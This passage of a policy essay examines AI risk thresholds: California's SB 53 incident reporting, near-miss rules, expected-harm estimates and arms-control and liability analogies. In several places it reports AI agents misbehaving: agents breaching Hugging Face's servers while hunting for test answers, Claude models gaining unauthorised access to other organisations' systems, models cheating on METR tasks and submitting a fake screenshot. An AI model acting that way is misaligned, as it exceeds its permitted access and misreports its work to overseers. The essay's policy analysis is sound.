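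The Office of Emergency Services defended the high bar, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...". A lower bar could indeed produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran 100,000 such tasks a month and a model tried to get round a restriction in one of every 500, making each attempt reportable would produce 200 reports a month from that developer alone. The office, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, would have to find the serious one among them.

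A low threshold could also discourage companies from looking for problems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 didn't require that review. If every discovery had exposed Anthropic to a penalty or an investigation, its lawyers might have advised against searching the old logs.

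Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that voluntarily share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI spent the summer answering questions from legislators and reporters, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. A competitor that had the same problem but didn't disclose it would have avoided this. KQED noted in July that other developers might have had incidents they hadn't reported. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed some, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

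The reporting burden is the weakest argument for the high threshold, at least for the reports SB 53 requires, which are short and confidential. Writing one would take very little time. Most of the work is probably deciding whether an event qualifies, which the current definition makes harder. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude trigger should carry only light duties. The reverse also applies here, so a light duty can have a broad trigger. Arnold and Llerena would keep today's narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. California's law instead sets one of its highest thresholds for these reports, which are among the lightest duties it imposes.

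The threshold may have resulted more from bargaining than from design. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that legislators had narrowed SB 53 in several significant ways to address opposition, including dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. However, they also lowered the figure for deaths from 100 to 50, which did not favour the companies.

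### Reporting near misses

A reporting rule can be based on effects and still apply before harm occurs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused it but did not. Aviation has used near-miss reports for decades. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

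"Could have" is hard to define. Two airliners that pass within 100 metres have clearly had a near miss, because everyone knows what a collision would do. It is much less clear how close the July agents came to a catastrophe. They were looking for test answers, and they breached a company that stores AI models, not a hospital or a power station. Someone could reasonably call the breach a small harm and not a near miss of anything larger.

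Arnold and Llerena avoid some of this difficulty by asking how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They would include events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach fits all three descriptions. They contrast it with a case in which METR caught a model submitting a screenshot of a fake web app instead of updating the real one. That model cheated too, but it harmed no outsider, and officials wouldn't learn much from one more example of such cheating. What counts as unexpected will change as people learn more, so Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to revise the categories without new legislation.

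They would also let a developer in the middle of an emergency send a simple notice first and a full report once it had dealt with the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which could be anonymous and combine several incidents.

GovAI also recommends making near misses reportable, including those during training, testing and internal use, which would remove any doubt about the exception for evaluations. It proposes trying out safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace agents to whoever runs them. In July, Hugging Face knew for days that an AI agent had attacked it but not who was running it.

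Later events most support GovAI's call for independent investigations. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the breach because OpenAI let them. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report is still the best public account of what the agents did, but it contains little about what OpenAI knew and when. The form SB 53 prescribes wouldn't have provided that information either.

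Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported on 24 August that OpenAI had asked for a stronger law, though it originally opposed SB 53. By then OpenAI had already dealt with the consequences of disclosing its own incident, so a rule that made its competitors disclose theirs would burden it relatively little, though that doesn't make the request a bad one.

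### California's recommendations

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to consider broader changes. His executive order asked for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside AI companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The agency that wrote the resulting report consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which had defended the existing threshold.

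Under the November report's recommendations, the state, not each company, would set the baseline standards, and independent testing would continue after models are deployed. Companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The independent checks would go further than two audit laws Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors from 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires a developer to be audited.

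The shutdown power needs its own threshold, which would be harder to write than a reporting rule because an unnecessary shutdown could interrupt a service that hundreds of millions of people use, while an unnecessary report wastes only a little time. But if the state had to wait for 50 deaths, the power would be nearly useless. Under the word "emergency", officials have to make a judgment much like that of a government that finds malware in its power grid and has to decide whether an attack is imminent. On 12 July, for instance, they would have had to decide whether 700 agents inside Hugging Face's servers were an emergency. They would also have had to know about the agents, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet told the public anything.

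None of these recommendations is law yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them starting in January. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. Moses notes that a bill with an urgency clause can take effect sooner, but this requires a two-thirds vote.

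## Can expected harm serve as a threshold set in advance?

A risk threshold keeps harm as the measure but applies before any harm occurs, by using a forecast in place of the event.

### A limit behind the limit

Koessler and colleagues made the case for thresholds based on expected harm in June 2024. One of their examples limits how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it refers directly to the harm people want to avoid. They also think it is harder to evaluate reliably, so they didn't want release decisions to depend on it alone. Under their proposal, a company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and make most of its decisions by testing for those capabilities.

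Few numerical thresholds followed at first. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) polled 166 experts in late 2024 because it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. Some company policies included figures. According to Jackson and colleagues, an early OpenAI draft suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed the figure. The AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Both figures measure how much a model helps an attacker but don't account for the number of attackers.

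### From a test score to a sum of money

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, goes much further. It translates the cyber thresholds of different companies into one unit, dollars of expected harm a year. For each kind of attack, the basic formula is:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The method starts with scenarios. The paper uses ten, ranging from phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks by governments on critical infrastructure.

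To estimate the harm without AI, the paper takes an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides it among the ten scenarios. For ransomware attacks on large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 percent success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion. The paper acknowledges that it chose these inputs to make the ten scenarios add up to $500 billion, so the scenario estimates are not independent of one another.

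A test score then supplies one of the numbers for attacks that use AI. The test is a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps, and no model released before 2026 had completed all of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. The paper therefore gives AI-assisted ransomware attacks on large companies a 60 percent chance of success. It also assumes that AI would lead to 10 percent more attempts:

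5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Across all ten scenarios, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year, counting only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50 to 60 percent, that scenario alone would add another $20 billion.

The last step adjusts the harm estimate for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's servers has a multiplier of 1. Publishing the weights has a multiplier of 2, because users can then remove the safety features. Restricting access to vetted customers cuts the estimated harm from low-skilled attackers to 0.1 percent of the public-access figure. It cuts the estimated harm from governments only to 9 percent, because their agents can pose as legitimate customers.

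| Release condition | Added harm a year, if cybercrime costs $500bn | If it costs $100bn | If it costs $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8bn | $27.2bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | $67.9bn | $13.6bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3bn | $7.9bn | $78.7bn |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32bn | $0.06bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01bn | Under $0.01bn | Under $0.01bn |

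The paper compares these figures with $1 billion, the amount used in California's SB 53. The comparison is rough because the law counts property damage from a single incident, while the table adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level to get below $1 billion. Vetting customers appears to achieve this, but the paper cites no source for its release factors and treats them as targets for auditors to check.

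The test score has little influence on the result. A model that failed the simulated attack every time would still add about $49.9 billion in expected harm a year, far above the reference point. Most of that harm would come from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. The estimate also leaves out defenders' use of AI, but even if that stopped three-quarters of the added harm from low-skilled attackers, $30.7 billion would remain.

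Perhaps for this reason, the cyber threshold the paper proposes doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the 32-step attack within a budget of 100 million tokens. The paper tries to guard against a lucky result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval it specifies, a single success meets this requirement, no matter how many attempts were made.

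A shared threshold of this kind would still have been useful in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied extra safeguards because the model had reached the company's High level. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed rule would have covered both models. It is a capability threshold based on a risk estimate, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended.

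### Where the formula stops working

The paper applies the same formula to biological weapons but does not arrive at a threshold. It divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and would multiply the chances of success at each stage. Records of breaches can correct a bad estimate for cybercrime, but there are practically no sophisticated modern biological attacks to learn from, so nobody has observed how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. No single test covers the whole process, remains difficult for current models and has outside validation.

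The paper instead describes a possible biological threshold, which could apply if a model at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in the 90th percentile of simulations, with most of the help coming at the stages of acquiring, formulating and delivering the agent. In Anthropic's trials with experts, models came close to doubling scores on a different measure, the quality of written laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 improved these scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The trials were small, and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals.

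Automated AI research needs a different approach because it has no particular attacker or victim. Faster progress could make several dangers worse at once, and there is no history from which to estimate the harm. The paper therefore proposes measuring the speed of progress directly, with a threshold of five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

This figure is consistent with two company policies. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to double the normal rate for a year. Three months at five times the normal rate gives 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the rate gives 24, so both are 12 months more than usual.

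On a combined index of benchmark scores, Mythos Preview was 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 but still below the threshold. But those gains came before Mythos Preview could help with research. If a new model did speed up research fivefold, the speedup would appear in the measure only when that model's successors arrived. Because the threshold relies on gains that have already happened, it is easier to check than an expected-harm estimate, but it is not really a forecast.

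### A network of probabilities

Multiplying three numbers also does not account for how they affect one another. If AI makes phishing emails more convincing, criminals may send more of them, and companies may buy better filters. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed representing such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which nodes influence which.

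In their phishing example, the nodes include how credible the messages are, how often defences detect them and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node could give the probability that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

The network updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that AI-written phishing is outpacing defences. A new trial then finds that office workers fall for AI-written emails unusually often. The analysts think this result had a 60 percent chance of occurring if defences are losing and a 20 percent chance if they are not. The updated probability is:

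(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

Analysts can also work backwards by assuming an intolerable outcome and seeing which causes become more likely. This would help them decide what to monitor, even if they never used the network as a legal trigger.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a figure that a regulator can compare with a limit, but treats defences as fixed. The Bayesian network can include defences and combine very different kinds of evidence, but Jackson and colleagues propose no numerical limit and leave society to decide what counts as intolerable.

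A large network also needs many inputs. If a node depends on five others with four possible states each, analysts need a separate set of probabilities for each of 1,024 combinations, and much of this would have to come from expert judgment. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add that a standard network can't represent feedback loops. Attackers and defenders form such a loop when they keep reacting to each other.

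### Forty deaths a year

A hypothetical example shows how much an estimate of expected harm can depend on one input. Suppose somebody attempts a biological attack once a year, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. Each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI and a 0.5 percent chance with a new model's help.

Without AI: 1 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

With AI: 1 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 expected deaths a year

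If a model would add 40 expected deaths a year and the regulator's limit is 10, the developer has to add safeguards that remove at least three-quarters of that risk before releasing the model.

If somebody attempts an attack only once every ten years, the added deaths fall to 4 a year and the developer can release the model without further safeguards, even though the model and its test results are the same. Police and intelligence services know about some past attempts, but others may have failed without anyone noticing, so two competent analysts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how often attacks are attempted.

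A tenfold error matters less when the estimate is far from the limit. If the first calculation had given 4,000 added deaths, a tenfold reduction would still leave 400. Similarly, the cyber model's estimated harm from public access to Mythos Preview stays above the $1 billion reference point even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. An expected-harm threshold is therefore more useful for clear cases than for the close ones that companies and regulators are likely to argue about.

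### Numerical limits for aircraft and reactors

Other industries have used numerical risk limits for decades. In American aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues report that under British nuclear regulation, the risk of death that accidents at a site pose to a person outside it should be no higher than roughly one in 10,000 a year, and the site should aim for one in a million a year.

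Nobody can check a figure of one in a billion by waiting for crashes. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 33 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers test the parts instead. Suppose an aircraft has three separate control systems, any one of which is enough to land it, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is:

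1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion

Engineers can run a pump for thousands of hours to find out how often it fails, and airlines record failures in service. The nuclear industry uses similar methods. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to break a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates.

AI has no equivalent of pumps and other parts with known failure rates, and nobody has a full list of the ways a general-purpose model could contribute to a disaster. The steps of an AI-assisted attack are also not independent. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related in this way, and Jackson and colleagues found that most current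 risk models assume the inputs are independent. Unlike mechanical parts, attackers also change their plans in response to safeguards.

At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed with nuclear and aviation representatives how AI compares with their fields. According to the OECD's summary, participants said that AI systems keep changing and that data on past incidents is scarce. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start estimating expected harm, but a weaker reason to rely on the estimates soon. Nuclear engineers could test valves and pumps before any serious accident, and a reactor design stays in use for decades, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months.

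### Believing the estimate

Critics worry that a figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement when it is mostly a chain of guesses. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies, and they differ sevenfold. It takes the first, 60 percent, from the simulated network. It gets the second, 8.4 percent, by multiplying estimates for the separate stages of an attack, many of them borrowed from a study of ransomware against smaller firms.

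Advocates of risk thresholds reply that companies already make such guesses without writing them down. If a company decides that a model needs extra protection at 50 percent on a biology test but not at 45 percent, it has made assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how much the model would help them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that tolerance or notice when the company relaxes it. This is a convincing argument for publishing the estimates, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to trigger a legal duty by themselves.

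Ranges can reduce the false precision. In the invented example, suppose each of the three inputs (the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the number of deaths) has a 90 percent range from a third of the central estimate to three times it. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in proportional terms, the result ranges from about 6 to 268 added deaths a year. A cautious regulator could apply its limit of 10 to the top of the range. With one attempt every ten years, the top would still be about 27, so the verdict would no longer change. However, more models that are harmless would also exceed the limit.

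Models of unprecedented events are harder to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no such records for AI-enabled pandemics, and the aim is to prevent the events that would provide them. The workshop's participants suggested checking individual parts of a model, for example by comparing a predicted benefit to novices with the result of a randomised trial. They also favoured building several models on different assumptions. Even if the models' estimates of total harm differed, the same safeguard might reduce harm most in all of them, and that could be enough to choose it.

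Outside forecasters might also help. Jackson and colleagues report that some generalists with good forecasting records may do as well as specialists on certain questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for questions as technical as one step of a cyberattack. Estimates from either group, like capability tests, miss dangers that nobody has thought of, but a safety limit requires an estimate of how bad things could be.

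An average can also hide a rare disaster. In the invented example, the 40 added deaths a year come from a 0.4 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. A model whose bad advice caused 40 separate fatal household accidents every year would get the same score, though most people would probably regard the model in the example as much more dangerous. The cyber estimate has this problem too, because its two most catastrophic scenarios, disruption of critical infrastructure and a national-scale compromise, together contribute only about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

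A regulator can deal with this by setting a separate limit on the chance of a large event. If it allowed a model to add no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, the biological model would exceed that limit 40 times over, while the model that caused household accidents would not exceed it. Koessler and colleagues' example rule already has this form, since it limits the likelihood of a given amount of damage.

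The people with the best data may also have the most to gain from a low estimate. If a developer would fail the threshold when an analyst assumes one attempted attack a year, it has a reason to prefer an analyst who assumes one every ten years. Some of the workshop's participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge them. They also thought that an organisation that advises a developer should not later audit it. Another suggestion was an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independent models, but participants noted that government pressure has sometimes made that panel's conclusions too cautious.

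Even with better estimates, someone would still have to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable. Participants at the 2025 summit warned that a precise probability can conceal the value judgment behind it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make that judgment, even if companies have to start making it without them.

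## Is the law on cyber force the right model for AI rules?

The law on cyber force judges an operation mainly by its results, so it needs no forecast of harm. Several writers want AI rules to work in a similar way. The law is a useful model for assigning responsibility after harm, but a poor one for preventing catastrophes. States don't rely on it for that purpose. When they want to keep other countries from building a weapon, they limit materials, quantities and performance.

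### The case for borrowing

An effects test doesn't need rewriting when technology changes. The prohibition on force that states agreed in 1945 covers malware nobody had imagined then, while a compute threshold from 2023 already misses some of the most capable models. A developer can't avoid an effects test by distilling a model or training it more efficiently. The test also measures the harm people care about, so a harmless translation model doesn't trigger it, however large.

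Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) make this argument most fully in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum. They call international law a "technology-neutral corpus of rules" that AI is unlikely to upset, provided governments keep the discussion to how people use the technology. They infer from two decades of cyber diplomacy that states agree more easily about use than about controlling innovation. They object that AI rules mostly try to anticipate harm and place duties on developers, while overlooking end users. Under their alternative, "reactive use-based governance", developers would share evidence of misuse and the law would hold users accountable.

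Legislators also seem to find uses easier to regulate than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that about half of the bans on particular uses were in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on particular capabilities. The European Union, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the use-based bans, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

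A rule about use isn't quite an effects threshold. A ban on using a model to design a nerve agent, for example, applies before anyone gets hurt. Rice and Lindsey Curtet's best evidence for reactive governance is that developers have traced hostile cyber activity to particular groups, sometimes before it did any harm. Their proposal can therefore respond to misuse without waiting for injuries. But it depends on developers monitoring their users, which they can't do once someone has downloaded a model.

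Some writers doubt that the law on cyber force is as technology-neutral as its supporters believe. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) objects that the second Tallinn Manual assumes a human operator made each targeting decision. But the workshop that the Lieber Institute reported on concluded that AI makes no qualitative difference that would stop existing law from applying.

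The law on cyber force is harder to apply to AI when nobody intended the harm. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, most commentators think a state breaks the prohibition only if it meant to use force, and most of those who have looked closely also require that it meant to use force against the state that was harmed. On that view, if a government sends an AI system to spy on a neighbour's network and the system wipes critical data by mistake, the government hasn't used force. Buchan disagrees and thinks the state should be responsible whatever it intended. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, also favours an objective standard, because there may be no human intention behind an AI system's behaviour.

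If the majority is right, the law on force is a test of both effects and intent. That would make it nearly useless as a model for regulating AI developers, who almost never intend the harms that worry regulators.

### An effects test that measures capability

Gupta and Reddie (2026) have gone furthest in turning the idea into a rule. In *The LLM Mirage*, they propose replacing compute thresholds with an effects-based definition of "AI weaponization". They take the definition from international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, not from the law on when states may use force.

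Some critics argue that compute thresholds target the wrong systems. Ukraine's military runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset, is for training a model to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither project needs close to 10^26 operations.

Under their definition, a system counts as weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to give material help towards either. It also counts if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do these things. They include capability because intent is "difficult to prove and insufficient for prevention". The capability must be immediate, so a crop-monitoring system that would need substantial retraining to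 recognise military targets is excluded. A model that can already write working exploits for unknown software flaws counts as weaponized, even if its developer only wants to sell office software.

Federal testers would apply the definition by running benchmarks continuously. For instance, they would check whether a model can propose a workable way to make a toxic molecule, not just describe one. If they found that a cluster of mid-range chips was enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds immediately.

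This is a sensible way to keep a hardware threshold up to date. But in practice it is a capability threshold, and the law of war mainly contributes a list of harms to test for. The list is rather broad, since "asymmetric advantage" could cover software for military logistics or intelligence analysis, which many governments would hesitate to call a weapon.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The law on force applies to states. Article 2(4) would not have covered the Hugging Face breach even if the damage had been enormous, because a private company was running the agents. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) explains that a state is responsible for AI systems that its agencies and contractors use, even when a system exceeds its instructions, but is not directly responsible for what private companies do.

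When private actors could cause harm across its borders, a state mostly owes its neighbours due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent that harm. What is reasonable depends on the activity, the scientific knowledge of the time and the state's means. A state that has made the effort isn't responsible for accidents or rogue actors, though it must notify countries that may be harmed. Chesterman points out that notification may not be enough to avert a catastrophe. States have accepted a stricter rule at least once, in the 1972 Space Liability Convention. It requires a country to pay for damage on the ground caused by an object launched from its territory, even if the country wasn't careless.

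*From Compute to Coercion* proposes building on due diligence, a part of international law that deals with prevention. It argues that although liability and the law on force both act too late, this alone doesn't justify relabelling AI-enabled influence campaigns and surveillance as force. Governments would instead require cloud companies to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and sometimes cut off access.

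The two kinds of rule also have different purposes, since the law on cyber force permits armed retaliation and AI rules mostly trigger reports and tests. California's law makes some kinds of misuse reportable only after more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a threshold better suited to military retaliation than to reporting. The law on force does allow a state to act against an imminent attack, but seldom just because an adversary has planted access in its systems.

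Finally, governments can refine an effects test case by case if they can recover from the harm in each case. Lawyers are still debating how the law applies to Stuxnet, NotPetya and the cyberattacks on Estonia, and that debate may help them judge the next operation. But if the first serious misuse of a biological AI model killed tens of millions of people, a clearer precedent would do little to make up for the harm.

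Someone who expects several smaller disasters to serve as warnings can reasonably accept a more reactive system than someone who thinks the first failure may be the worst. The Hugging Face breach supports the more hopeful view, since it did little damage and led California to reconsider its law. The record on cyber force is less encouraging, because operations that killed no one have not led to a formal accusation of force that could settle where the threshold lies.

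### How states control weapons in advance

The law on force would apply to a nuclear strike, but to keep more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, states track plutonium instead of relying on that law.

The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" in its 2022 safeguards glossary as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device ...". That amount is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which would need more enrichment first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

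These figures are the amounts whose disappearance inspectors aim to detect, not limits on what a country may own. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to notice a loss faster when the material takes less time to convert.

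Critics have long considered the quantities too large. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, noted that the Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium. By their estimate, the same design with only 3 kg would have exploded with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and a skilled designer could achieve that with 1 kg. They asked the agency to cut its figures about eightfold. Better bomb designs get more explosive force from each kilogram, much as better algorithms get more capability from each operation.

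Their example of a fuel plant shows why the agency might hesitate. The plant handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kg gets stuck in the equipment. The operators can measure the stuck material only to within 10 percent. After five years, the uncertainty is:

0.1 × 15 kg × 5 = 7.5 kg

With a threshold of 8 kg, inspectors become seriously concerned after about five years, but if it were 1 kg, they would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year.

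*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that the agency still uses 8 kg, although the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Moore estimates that adopting the American figure would require about twice as many inspections, which makes any change politically difficult for an agency short of money. Countries can also avoid the count altogether. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme outside the sites they monitored.

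The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also relies on quantities. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how useful they are as weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them.

| Chemicals | Example | Limit or declaration line | When routine inspection applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 1 tonne in total per country, for permitted purposes only | At declared facilities |
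| Schedule 2, strictest group | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Declare above 1 kg a year | Above 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a nerve agent once sold as a pesticide | Declare above 100 kg a year | Above 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | Declare above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declare above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

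Only the Schedule 1 figure is a cap. The others determine what governments must declare, so that inspectors can check whether a factory's output matches its stated purpose.

The lists went out of date because chemists invented new poisons. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. The treaty's members agreed to add these agents to the schedules only in November 2019, their first change to the lists. Syria's government used chlorine, which isn't on any schedule because waterworks and factories need so much of it.

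Both attacks still broke the treaty, which bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The schedules only determine what governments declare and what inspectors routinely check. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure, since the European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that seven governments began in 1987, uses a pure capability threshold. By default, members refuse to export any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The weight is roughly that of a simple early nuclear warhead, and the distance is about what a country would need to strike important targets in a small region. A missile with a shorter normal range still counts if it could reach 300 km with a lighter payload of at least 500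 kg.

Manufacturers have designed missiles to fall just below these figures. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. The threshold also became too broad, because it covered large surveillance drones, which are slow and usually return home. In 2020 the United States announced that it would no longer presume that exports of drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour should be refused. By then China, which isn't a member, had been selling armed drones to several countries that couldn't buy American ones.

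All of these arrangements have become outdated or been evaded, yet governments keep using them because the alternative is to wait for an attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that arms-control proposals for AI often take the same approach, singling out specific, well-defined capabilities partly because the limits have to be verifiable.

An important part of verification, detecting theft, would be harder for AI than for plutonium. Removing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a shortage that inspectors can find, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The thief also doesn't need weeks to convert the weights into a usable form, as a plutonium thief would.

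Chips are easier to count. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield points out that each item controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. He proposes an international agency to check national AI rules, with advanced chips reserved for countries that comply. Chesterman had proposed a similar agency in 2021 to enforce a few red lines. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and they have since done so.

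### Shavell's four conditions

Weapons treaties don't settle whether a country should regulate its own AI companies in advance or let courts deal with harm afterward. Steven Shavell, whose three stages of legal intervention appeared earlier, compared these options in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that caused the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

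Ability to pay gives the clearest answer for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the most the developer can lose is everything it owns, so its own expected loss is:

$500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million

If a $1 billion safeguard would remove the risk, the developer saves money by leaving it out, even though the safeguard is worth $10 billion to everyone else.

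The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, and that developers carry insurance. Companies would then pay for some of the risk while they can still afford to. But the punitive damages work only if smaller harms come first, and insurers are unlikely to cover a $10 trillion loss.

A developer might also never face a lawsuit. Shavell expected this when harm is spread thinly over many victims, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. For example, someone who released a pathogen might have used two chatbots, a search engine and a university course. The victims would have to show that the attack would not have happened without a particular model, and a court might decide that the attacker alone was to blame.

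This is more open to dispute than the ability to pay. The traces Rice and Lindsey Curtet describe suggest a company hosting its own model could often find the relevant conversations. But it would be looking for evidence against itself, and a model running on the attacker's own computer might leave no records at all. Chesterman suggests a global requirement that the conduct of AI systems remain traceable to someone with a presence in at least one country. This would make liability work better, but governments would have to impose it in advance.

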